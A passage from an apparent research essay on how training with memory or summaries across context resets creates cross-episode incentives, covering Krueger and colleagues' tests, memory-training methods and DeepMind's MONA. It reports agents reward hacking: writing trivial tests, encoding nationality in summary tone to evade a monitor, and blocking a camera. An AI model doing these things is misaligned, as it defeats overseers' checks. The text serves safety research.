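The second explanation doesn't require an outer loop. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so the reward that follows cooperation tends to include the benefit of earlier cooperation. A learner that compares average rewards can credit the current action with that benefit.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. Their version ignored future reward and chose at random 10% of the time. If both rows of the table came up equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats its last action, so most defections follow another defection and earn −1/2, while most cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0.

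The agent then alternates between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting. While it is mostly cooperating, its occasional random defections earn 0.45 on average, so its estimate for defecting rises until it switches. It then defects at almost every step and mostly earns −1/2, so the estimate falls quickly and the agent switches back. The defecting phases stay short because the agent gets new evidence against defection at nearly every step, whereas during a cooperative phase it defects only about one step in twenty.

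In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, and the two estimates stayed close together. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, ten agents mostly cooperated, with both estimates near −0.07. The others settled on defection, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

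To get this result, the researchers gave the agent an artificial first memory of defecting and earning −1/2 and always started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can fail the test without any outer loop, but it doesn't suggest that Q-learning usually does.

Research on pricing algorithms has found a similar effect between two separate learners, whereas in Krueger and colleagues' test the second learner is the agent's own past self. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) found that the estimates of independent Q-learners tend to move together, which sustains cooperation even though neither program monitors or punishes the other. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes the result as alternating phases of cooperation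 and defection, and reports that the effect disappears once the learners choose at random often enough.

A theorem also helps explain why the cooperative agents never settled. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners whose rewards depend on their own policy as well as their actions. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it chooses is the best one, given that the agent follows that policy. They proved that a learner that estimates the value of its actions can converge only to a ratifiable policy, and that in some cases it can't converge at all. Constant cooperation isn't ratifiable in this game, because an agent that always cooperates could gain 1/2 by defecting. If the theorem carries over to this setting, such a learner can settle on defection or keep switching, and both happened in the 30 runs.

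### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run several learners in separate copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy after every step. When a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the cooperator does worse when an outer loop compares the two. Swapping also breaks the link between a learner's current action and the position it starts from.

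In both small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of plain training. With Q-learning, it kept every run from becoming mostly cooperative. The main exception was population-based training with ten agents and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method is supposed to work when there are more learners than steps between selections. This setting easily meets that condition, so the condition doesn't guarantee that the incentive stays fully hidden.

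Swapping failed in a larger test that simulated a news recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time the system put an article at the top of a user's page, that type of user became more interested in similar articles. Users also became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interested them. Some drift in the users was therefore inevitable, and the researchers wanted to know whether an outer loop would increase it.

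Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and made both the interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra drift appeared only among systems with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong systems can take advantage of the incentive.

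Context swapping made no significant difference to the drift under population-based training, and without an outer loop it mainly made learning harder. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this problem. The copies of the simulation come to have different groups of users, so a recommendation that works in one copy may be wrong in another, and a system that moves between copies at every step can't adapt to any of them.

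### From one bit to a memory file

Krueger and colleagues didn't train language models, so applying their results to a memory file is an inference. Suppose a developer trains a model on a series of episodes and leaves a notebook in place between them. If good notes raise later scores, there is a cross-episode incentive. The results for plain training suggest that the notebook alone won't necessarily lead the model to act on that incentive, provided that each update counts only the reward from its own episode. The developer would still have to check the rest of the training process, because setting a learner to ignore future reward didn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour in these tests.

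A laboratory might run an outer loop by training ten versions of a model, each with its own notebook, and keeping the one that scores best in the twentieth session. As in Carlsmith's StarCraft example, this favours versions whose early sessions helped the later ones. Less formal choices may have a similar effect. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a LessWrong post, points out that engineers who adjust a training setup and keep what works are also running a kind of outer loop, though it is a weak one and nobody seems to have measured its effect. Large populations failed the small tests most often, and developers can't afford to train a thousand copies of a large model. But a company that chooses between models by how well they finish long projects is selecting directly for results that span many sessions.

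Correlation could matter if a training method averages scores over episodes that started with different notebooks. A model that usually takes careful notes will also tend to inherit them, and the resulting high scores may make note-taking look more useful within the episode than it is. A developer could reduce this problem by starting several episodes from identical copies of one notebook and comparing them only with each other. Differences in score would then reflect what the model did in each episode, because all the episodes inherited the same notes.

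Context swapping would mean giving each model a notebook that a different model wrote. This would probably do little to break the correlation if every episode trains the same set of weights, because the notebook would come from another copy of the same model with the same habits. Swapping also probably requires the notebooks to be interchangeable. Session 5 of the classifier project can't do much with notes from a translation project, just as the recommendation systems couldn't use what they had learned about other users.

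The small test also can't show whether a model has acquired an objective. Training can make an agent with one adjustable number more likely to cooperate, but the agent can't represent the next step or want anything from it. Commenters on *Non-myopia stories* disagreed about whether selection would lead a more capable system to plan for future reward. One argued that it would only copy behaviour that had already earned reward. Another replied that a model that plans ahead would adapt faster and so be selected.

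The test may exaggerate the risk, because half of the available actions are cooperative and the benefit arrives one step later. A language model would have to discover which notes help, and the benefit might come many sessions later and depend on many other things. But the test may also understate the risk, because its agent knows nothing about its situation, while a capable model might work out that other episodes exist and that similar models run in them.

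Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, describe how such reasoning could lead even a model with short-sighted goals to cooperate. In their example, an agent that presses a button gains 1 now, but the next episode's agent loses 10. An agent might reason that earlier agents think as it does, so if it refrains from pressing, they probably refrained too and spared it the loss. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) raises a similar possibility for language models trained only to predict the next piece of text, and cites Krueger and colleagues' tests as a simple model of it. Both works offer only arguments, and neither reports a model that reasoned this way. *Non-myopia stories* answers that training would work against such reasoning whenever it lowered reward, much as Carlsmith answers the worry about goals that outlast the episode.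 An experiment on the question would need agents that can read what earlier episodes left behind, such as the language agents in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), which keep reflections and past attempts from one episode to the next.

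## Training language models across context resets

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models to write notes that they read after the software clears their context window. The groups reward the final result and also credit that reward to the earlier notes. Each context may be short, but the incentivized episode covers all the contexts that share the reward.

### How reward reaches a note

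Take two sessions of the classifier project. In the first, the model works for an hour and ends by writing a note, m. In the second, it starts with an empty context window, reads m and works for another hour. The sessions earn rewards R₁ and R₂. The groups use policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE from the one-bit test, and treat each piece of text the model wrote as an action. For the note, the average update is

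E[(R₁ + γR₂) ∇ log π(m | h)].

In this formula, h is everything in the context window when the model wrote the note, and π(m | h) is the probability that the model would write that note given h. ∇ log π is the change in weights that makes the note more likely, E is an average over many runs, and γ is the share of session 2's reward that training credits to session 1. The incentivized episode for the note ends with session 1 if γ is zero and covers both sessions if γ is above zero.

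Suppose a careful note takes time away from experiments. It lowers the chance that session 1 succeeds from 60% to 50% and raises the chance that session 2 succeeds from 40% to 70%. Each success earns a reward of 1. If the model writes a careful note with probability q, and one adjustable number sets q as in the one-bit test, the average push on that number is

q(1 − q)(0.3γ − 0.1).

Training strengthens the habit of writing careful notes only if γ is above one third. If careful notes did not lower the reward for session 1, training at γ = 0 would, on average, neither strengthen nor weaken the habit.

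Developers can combine memory and training in four ways. A checkpoint, in the last row, is a saved copy of the model's weights.

| Arrangement | Average push towards careful notes | Does a cross-episode incentive reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers add memory only after training | None | No, because no update depends on a later session |
| Training includes memory but scores each session alone | −0.1 × q(1 − q) | Not through the direct update |
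| Training scores the sessions jointly, with γ = 1 | +0.2 × q(1 − q) | Yes, directly |
| Training scores each session alone, and developers keep the checkpoint with the best joint result | −0.1 × q(1 − q), followed by selection for careful notes | Yes, through the selection |

In the last arrangement, selection between checkpoints favours careful notes, but every ordinary update makes them less likely. Suppose one checkpoint writes careful notes 90% of the time and another 10%. Their average rewards over both sessions are 1.18 and 1.02, but single results are noisy, so a developer would need about 150 two-session trials of each checkpoint for that difference to be twice its standard error. One round of selection at the end can only pick the checkpoint that has lost the least of the habit, whereas an outer loop that selects repeatedly could strengthen it.

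### One reward for a chain of notes

The best-known methods score the sessions together. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer several questions by searching Wikipedia. On each turn, the model writes an "internal state" of notes and reasoning, then a search query. The software adds the search results, the model writes a new state, and the software then deletes the old state, query and results. The reward depends only on whether the final answers are right, so the model isn't rewarded directly for good notes.

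These deletions complicate training because an update needs the probability of each word given what the model could read when it wrote that word, and the context kept changing. Zhou and colleagues join all the turns into one long sequence and, when computing each word's probability, mask whatever the software had deleted before the model wrote that word. The final reward can then raise the probability of a note written many deletions earlier.

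The model trained on pairs of questions and was tested on up to sixteen at once. On pairs, it averaged 0.71 correct answers, slightly below the 0.73 of an untrained model that was twice as large and kept its full history. On sets of sixteen, it averaged 1.97 correct answers to the larger model's 0.57, and its longest context was about a quarter as long. The paper calls this a 3.5-fold improvement, but the model still answered only about two of the sixteen questions correctly. An untrained model of the same size, with the same deletions from its context, averaged 0.40. Training probably improved both searching and note-taking, but these results don't show how much each contributed.

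*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reading. The software splits a document into chunks of 5,000 tokens. For each chunk, it starts a new conversation with the question, the chunk and a memory of about 1,000 tokens, and the model rewrites the memory. In a final conversation, the model answers using only the question and the memory.

The model makes several attempts at each question, and attempt i gets the advantage

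Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R),

where Rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training applies this number to everything the model wrote in every conversation of that attempt. A document of 60,000 tokens, the length used in training, produces twelve memories and one answer. If half of the attempts succeed, all thirteen conversations in a successful attempt get +½. If the fifth memory in another attempt drops a fact and the answer is wrong, all thirteen get −½, including the four memories written before the mistake. Training can sort this out only by averaging over many attempts.

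The smaller of the two trained models answered 81% of questions about documents of 7,000 tokens and 72% about documents of 3.5 million tokens, which require about 700 rewrites of the memory. A larger model built for contexts of a million tokens fell from 60% on the shortest documents to 0% at 896,000 tokens. Without training, the memory procedure still helped somewhat, but accuracy fell substantially as documents grew. The researchers also put one key fact at the start of the document and another at the end, so the memory had to preserve the first through the entire text. Accuracy was no lower than with the facts placed randomly.

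In *Beyond the Context Window*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended joint training to agents that use tools. In their method, SUPO, the model summarises its history when the history gets too long, then continues from the original task and the summary. They proved that the gradient for the whole run is a sum of terms, one for each stretch of work between summaries. Existing training software can therefore treat each stretch as a separate run, as long as every stretch gets credit for the final result.

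The credit each stretch gets depends on how training averages the reward. Suppose one attempt succeeds after seven summaries, so it has eight stretches, and another fails with no summaries. If training averages over attempts, the mean reward is ½ and each stretch of the successful attempt gets +½. If it averages over stretches, the mean is 8/9 and each gets only +1/9. The second method therefore dilutes credit for the successes that needed the most handoffs. On a set of function-calling tasks, the second method reached 42.1% accuracy, while ordinary training with a context window eight times as large reached 44.5%.

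SUPO also excludes from training any attempt that runs out of steps or summaries before answering. When the researchers counted these attempts as failures, the model stopped using summaries properly. Joint reward can evidently discourage handoffs as well as encourage them, because long attempts fail more often and each failure counts against every note in the attempt.

An earlier version of the paper, *Scaling LLM Multi-Turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (2025), reports that SUPO raised accuracy by 14 points over ordinary training on research questions that need many web searches. The model wrote at most two summaries per attempt in training, but accuracy rose further, to 60%, when the researchers allowed up to 23 in testing.

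### Reward across repeated attempts

In the methods above, the model has one task and success comes at the end. LaMer, the method introduced in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, uses something closer to a series of separate episodes. The model gets up to three attempts at the same task, each with its own reward and the same starting position. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, which it can read in the following attempt.

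Training credits an action in the first attempt with

G₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃,

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from the three attempts. The default γ is 0.6, so a success in the second attempt counts 0.6 towards what the model did in the first, and a success in the third counts 0.36. Training strengthens or weakens each reflection according to the reward of the next attempt. Unlike Krueger and colleagues, who set the weight on future reward to zero and looked for leaks, the developers of LaMer built the incentive in.

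The experiment compared LaMer with GiGPO, which trains on single attempts. Both used Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion weights. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper and Webshop (a simulated online shop). The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | First attempt, GiGPO | First attempt, LaMer | Within three attempts, GiGPO | Within three attempts, LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
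| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the LaMer model did worse at first and much better by the end, which is the pattern its reward favours. If a success counts as 1 and every other detail is ignored, the MineSweeper figures give LaMer a discounted total of about 0.60 and GiGPO about 0.54. The LaMer model also varied its moves more from one run to the next, which fits with it using early attempts to gather information. In MineSweeper, where hidden information matters most, a γ of 0.9 worked better than 0.6.

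Alternatively, the LaMer model's first attempts may have been weaker because it had less practice at them. Each update used up to 24 attempts per task under both methods, but all 24 were first attempts under GiGPO, while only eight were under LaMer. Training LaMer with γ set to zero would help to separate the two explanations, because the model would make the same number of first attempts but they would get no credit from later ones.

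The trained model succeeded within three attempts on 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles when it could read only its reflections, compared with 34.8% when it could read only the record of its earlier moves. Reflections did not help the untrained model, which solved 12.1% of the puzzles with them and 12.9% without.

### Scoring the notes themselves

Those results suggest that developers would want joint training because a model trained without resets may not cope well with them later. *ReSum* (2025), which also shares the final answer's reward among all stretches of a run, found that ordinary training improved an agent that kept its full history, but the gains didn't carry over when the same agent worked from summaries. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to split off a subtask and keep only a summary of its outcome. These agents matched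 or beat agents that kept everything, with an active context a tenth of the size.

More recent work tries to assign credit more precisely. *ContextPilot* (2026) estimates the contribution of each change the model makes to its context, rather than giving the final reward equally to every change. *FoldAct* (2025) calculates separate updates for summaries and for actions, because a short summary can otherwise have little effect on an update that also covers thousands of words of ordinary work. It also trains the model to act after a summary as it would have acted with the full history.

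*RECAP* (2026) adds a reward for the summary itself, based on how much it distorts what the model does next. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains summaries only on task success. It argues against scoring summaries separately because a measure designed in advance may miss details that turn out to matter.

This dispute affects the length of the incentivized episode as well as the accuracy of the training. If a developer scored a summary only by comparing the model's next few actions with and without it, training could improve the summary without giving it any credit for the eventual result. *RECAP*, however, keeps the reward for task success alongside the new one.

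*Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (Li, Lyu et al., 2026) instead divides the work between two models. A small model decides what to keep in the context of a larger model that does the task. Reinforcement learning changes only the small model, so only that model is trained under the cross-episode incentive. A laboratory could use this design to keep its most capable model out of joint training, but it would have to watch the small model closely, since that model controls what the capable one can read.

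### What developers disclose

Commercial developers have adopted trained compaction but explain little about the reward used to train it. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes its coding model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". It also reports internal runs of more than 24 hours and coherent work over millions of tokens.

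OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) repeats the statement about training and lists some of the tasks, such as proposing changes to a code repository and reviewing other people's changes. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI assigned reward across context windows. OpenAI may have shared the final reward among all the windows, as SUPO does, trained the model to imitate good summaries, or both. The 24-hour runs don't show how long the training tasks were, because SUPO's agents could use many more summaries in testing than in training.

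The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a model that summarises the results of its earlier tool calls when its context passes 80,000 tokens, then continues from the summary. The developers chose that threshold after comparing several. In some cases the model discards part or all of its history and resumes or restarts. The report treats such measures as necessary for reinforcement learning with tools, because tool results make the length of a run hard to control.

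Cursor, which makes coding software, has a model called Composer that also summarises its own work. Cursor has used reinforcement learning on data from real coding sessions to improve Composer, with updates as often as every five hours. Such frequent updates blur the first of the four arrangements, because a developer might add memory files only after release but then train on sessions that used them, which makes the memory part of training. Whether this creates a cross-episode incentive depends on whether the developer scores each session alone or credits it with what happened in later ones.

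To assess safety, outsiders would need to know the longest stretch of work that shares a reward. In the published experiments, that stretch is one document, one set of questions or three attempts at a puzzle, which is longer than a context window but far shorter than a research project.

### From an incentive to an objective

Joint training gives a model a cross-episode incentive and strengthens whatever behaviour responds to it. The model may learn only to take good notes on the task at hand, or it may acquire a cross-episode objective, which is a broader concern for later results.

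One reason to think the training teaches only a narrow skill is that it requires so little. MemAgent gives its model the question each time the model rewrites the memory, so the model can do well by copying down any fact that seems relevant, without representing the later conversation in which it will need the fact. A model that did think about that conversation would earn no more reward if it wrote the same notes. In most of these methods, the software also tells the model when to write a summary, so the model never has to decide to help a later session.

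Success on longer tasks is compatible with this view. MemAgent rewrote its memory about 12 times in training and about 700 times in testing, but a behavior that works at each step can work for any number of steps. In an ablation, the memory procedure also helped a little before any training, so training may mainly have improved an ability the model already had.

Carlsmith gives another reason to expect small changes, which is that gradient training moves the weights in tiny steps, each of which has to raise the reward. He imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, and doubts that any tiny change to the connections in the man's brain would make him devote himself to the distant future. Such steps can probably make a model better at choosing which facts to copy, but they may not be able to give it a new general concern. Carlsmith doesn't rule out the larger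 change, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a system with billions of weights are unreliable.

The case for a broader concern is stronger when the training covers many kinds of work. In a long coding project, a session can help later ones by writing notes, adding tests, choosing clear names, repairing data or leaving the program in working order. A model could learn a separate habit for each, or it could learn a single disposition to make the rest of the project go well, which would also cover situations that never came up in training. The more varied the work, the more plausible it is that the single disposition is easier to learn.

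LaMer offers some support for this, because its training shapes the moves in the first attempt as well as the notes. After training on four kinds of simulated household chore, the model also did better on two new kinds. It succeeded 81% of the time on one and 50% on the other, compared with 58% and 36% after single-attempt training. However, a general routine of exploring, reflecting and trying again would explain these results just as well, and it needn't involve any concern for what happens later.

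Carlsmith expects pressure against goals that outlast the episode. Under joint training, the incentivized episode includes the next session, so this pressure applies only to goals that extend beyond the sessions that share a reward. His remedy is to train models to refuse trades of less reward now for more later. Joint training instead rewards the model for accepting such trades, as long as the benefit arrives before the final score.

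A model might then extend the concern beyond that point. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train a model to collect gold coins in each episode, and it acquires the goal of collecting coins over all time. The two goals lead to the same behaviour if the model doesn't know that other episodes exist, or rarely gets the chance to trade coins now for coins later. Similarly, a model that has nearly always had another session ahead of it may learn to prepare for the next session without learning when to stop preparing. Carlsmith also thinks a model could begin with a messy set of habits and only later, on reflection, settle on a long-term goal that accounts for them. He doubts that this must happen, since many people never reflect this way and those who do often keep their short-term goals.

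None of these experiments shows whether the models learned a narrow skill or a broad concern, because the researchers measured task success, which both predict. A few changes to the existing set-ups would be more informative. For example, MEM1's software tells the model how many turns it has left, so an experimenter could tell it that the current turn is the last and see whether it still writes notes. A model with a fixed habit would probably write much the same notes, though a model that stopped could have learned to react to that particular number.

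A better test would use a helpful act other than writing a note. In the classifier project, session 1 could have the option to repair the mislabelled data, which would lower its own score somewhat, with no instruction to consider later sessions. The experimenter could then change the setup so that the repair helped a different project, whose score was not part of the shared reward. A model that still made the repair would be acting on something broader than the incentive it had in training.

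Even that result would need a comparison, because a model might repair the data without any joint training. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often leave things tidy for their colleagues. For the comparison, the experimenter would have to train a second copy on the same sessions, with the same notebook, but score each session alone.

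## Training that keeps the state but stops the reward

Joint training credits a note with whatever follows it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a method that removes this credit, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each step can still read what earlier steps left behind, but training never rewards a step for what happens after it. An overseer judges how promising the step looks, and that judgement becomes part of the step's reward.

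The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps that would achieve nothing on their own, such as disabling a check and then doing something the check would have caught.

### The training rule

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in state s, at step i, that maximises

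r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ)],

where the sum runs over all later steps j and γ discounts rewards that arrive later. MONA maximises

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The sum over later steps has gone. The state sᵢ still contains everything that earlier steps wrote, so the effective horizon can be as long as before, while the incentivized episode is a single step.

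Developers cut each recorded run into single steps, add an overseer's approval to each step's reward, and apply the usual update as if every step were a complete episode. The overseer can study a step for as long as she likes, but she must base her approval on what she predicts the action will cause, not on what it actually caused.

Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of which quantities affect which to prove that this objective gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a bad step look good.

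### Tests, loans and a camera

The researchers compared the two methods in three environments. In the main comparison, both methods used the same feedback, but only ordinary training passed reward back to earlier steps.

In the first environment, an agent running on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solves small programming problems by writing ten tests, then a program that should pass them. Another copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, and this score counts ten times as much as the tests' score. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer because the model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it.

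Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program, and the tests get full marks, worth 0.1, whether they are thorough or trivial. The program then passes 70% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 either way.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back. The approval gave no credit for covering the problem, so the MONA agent's more varied tests probably reflect habits of the original model that the agent had no incentive to drop during training.

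The second environment is closer to a handoff. The agent summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. In the invented data, cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

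The ordinary agent scored well above that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the switch made no difference. It missed up to 0.6 in measured reward per application, all of which would have come from using information that the designers wanted it to ignore.

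The ordinary agent's code also became more private. The researchers gave its summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared the copy's decisions with the agent's. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, but the agent later did better because it had learned to read its own hints. Notebook entries could change in the same way, so that later sessions understand something in them that a human reader misses.

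The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. But an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole. The approval was calculated from how well an agent that behaves as intended could expect to do, so it is close to what an ideal overseer would give.

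With this approval, the short-sighted agent pushed in one box and stopped, while agents trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera. MONA therefore roughly halved the reward the agent could earn. Without any approval, an agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, so most of the agent's foresight came from the approval. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned this behavior. This suggests that MONA can remove a hack as well as keep agents from discovering one.

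All three environments are simple, and the researchers built them to make hacking easy to see. In a fourth environment, two agents bid in a series of auctions, but ordinary training did not produce the expected collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

Little follow-up work exists. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports final figures for the camera environment from a version that uses neural networks. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases. These figures come from data the original team released, so they aren't an independent replication.

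Heath then replaced the ideal approval with the difference between the predictions of two simple classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has little chance to hack, and Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The classifiers also had to learn what hacking looks like, whereas MONA is supposed to work when overseers can't recognise it.

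### An agent in a sealed room

An earlier theoretical design separates memory from reward even more sharply. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets zero reward for any steps that remain.

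In episode i, the agent maximises

E[Σ r(i, j) | everything observed in episodes before i],

where the sum covers only the steps j of episode i. The agent learns from its whole history but plans for the reward of one episode. Whatever it might cause outside can happen only after the door opens, when it can no longer earn anything in that episode. Power in the outside world is therefore useless to it. A purely short-sighted agent would also have no reason to explore for the benefit of later episodes, so a separate rule sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, and does so less often as the agent has less to learn.

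The sealed room isn't enough, because the agent has to learn how its rewards arise. Its experience could fit equally well with the theory that the reward is what the operator types and the theory that it is whatever number the computer has stored. An agent that believed the second theory might persuade the operator to have someone alter the stored number after leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues therefore give a lower starting probability to theories that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies the probability by a factor β below 1. With β = ½, a theory that needs ten extra cells starts about a thousand times less probable.

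The results depend on these assumptions:

- The theories that the agent considers include the true one, and its candidate descriptions of the mentor include the correct one.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory in which the agent's actions affect its reward by way of the outside world needs more memory than the true theory.
- No information leaves the room during an episode, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

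Given these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The agent also eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Meeting the first assumption requires so many theories that no real computer could run the agent. Cohen and colleagues support the second only with rough evidence that successful game-playing programs tend to use more memory in larger environments. The proof concerns the long run, and they have only informal arguments about how the agent behaves before then.

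The operator has to score a proposal before anyone can leave the room to try it, so the score works much like MONA's approval. It has the same weakness, since the agent benefits from a convincing answer even when the answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people study a failed proposal between episodes and, when a new proposal arrives, ask the agent in the next episode for the best argument against the new one. This makes the operators better judges over time, and people carry the lessons between episodes.

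### Approving notebook entries

The classifier project shows how MONA would change the use of a research notebook. When session 4 was credited only for its own score, it did better to tune a setting, which gained it one point, than to write the label-cleaning script, which was worth eight points to later sessions. Under MONA, an approver would add her estimate of each action's future benefit, measured in the same points. If she expected no further benefit from the tuning, the script would earn more reward whenever she valued it at more than one point, so she could guess three instead of eight and still steer the agent correctly.

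The overseer might be the scientist in charge or a separate model with fixed weights. The overseer could read the entry, the code, the notebook so far and the agent's explanation, and inspect a sample of the labels that the script flags, but couldn't wait to see whether session 9 did better. Each step here is a whole hour-long session, so the agent can still hack within it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than an overseer can judge accurately, so an hour of dense coding may be too long.

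They also list ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. For the script, these would be:

| How the approver scores the script | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help her finish the project herself | She rejects good work that she couldn't continue |
| Predicts how much it will help if the agent continues | She misses benefits that she can't foresee |
| Asks a research team or a prediction market | Forecasters may notice a hidden trick and count it as a benefit |
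| Continues the project from the entry herself and scores the result | The entry can nudge her into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent continue in a simulation and scores the result | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| Waits for the final result | This is ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second approach to be right in many cases. The fifth approach would be especially weak in machine-learning research, where a simulated project could use the same code and data as the real one.

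The MONA paper tested the danger of the lower rows in the loan environment. A frozen model read each summary and decided on the loan, and the result was used as approval for the summary. MONA's update was unchanged, but the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary so that the frozen model would decide correctly. Hacking returned even though training never passed reward between steps.

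Training the approver on finished projects could cause a similar problem more slowly. Suppose some earlier cleaning scripts also removed difficult images from the test data, which lowered the measured error. An approver trained to predict measured error would learn to favour such scripts, perhaps without anyone knowing why. The approver would score each entry before that entry's effects were known, but the score would still reward removing difficult images. A person who ran many projects could learn the same wrong lesson unless somebody investigated why the successful ones had succeeded.

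Other developers often want step-level rewards to reflect results. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists one method that adjusts rewards for parts of a run in hindsight and another that makes the reward for a model's reasoning depend on how its code runs. Such methods help with credit assignment, but they would undo the separation between step rewards and later results that MONA relies on.

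### Research that nobody can judge in advance

An agent trained on approval can learn only what the approver can recognise as promising. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They doubt MONA could have found it. Important research ideas can also look unpromising at first.

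One reply is that judging a plan is usually easier than devising it. Approval during training can also be slow and expensive, so a whole research team could study a single step if necessary. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from each position, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. That condition may not hold in open-ended research, where even the expert may not know how well she would do.

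Rewarding final results doesn't avoid this problem if people can't judge those results either. In the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post, also called *MONA*, one commenter expects judges to be fooled into approving steps that look good but accomplish nothing. Another replies that an agent can more easily fool a person about the result of several weeks' work than about one step. That seems right for many research tasks, although a series of reasonable steps can still lead to a bad conclusion.

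Approving experiments before their results are known might even improve some research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied abandoned reasonable hypotheses after small, weak tests, and a reviewer who approved each experiment's design in advance could have asked for a fairer test. Heath compares outcome-based reward in automated science to p-hacking, adjusting data or analysis until a result looks statistically significant. But rewarding only adherence to a preregistered plan may leave the agent too little freedom to discover anything.

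A reader also asked whether the overseer model could just choose the actions itself. In the loan environment, the overseer and the agent started as the same model, and training with MONA improved the agent's decisions beyond that starting point. But the reward also included whether each loan decision was correct, so the improvement didn't come from the overseer's judgement alone.

### The cost to developers

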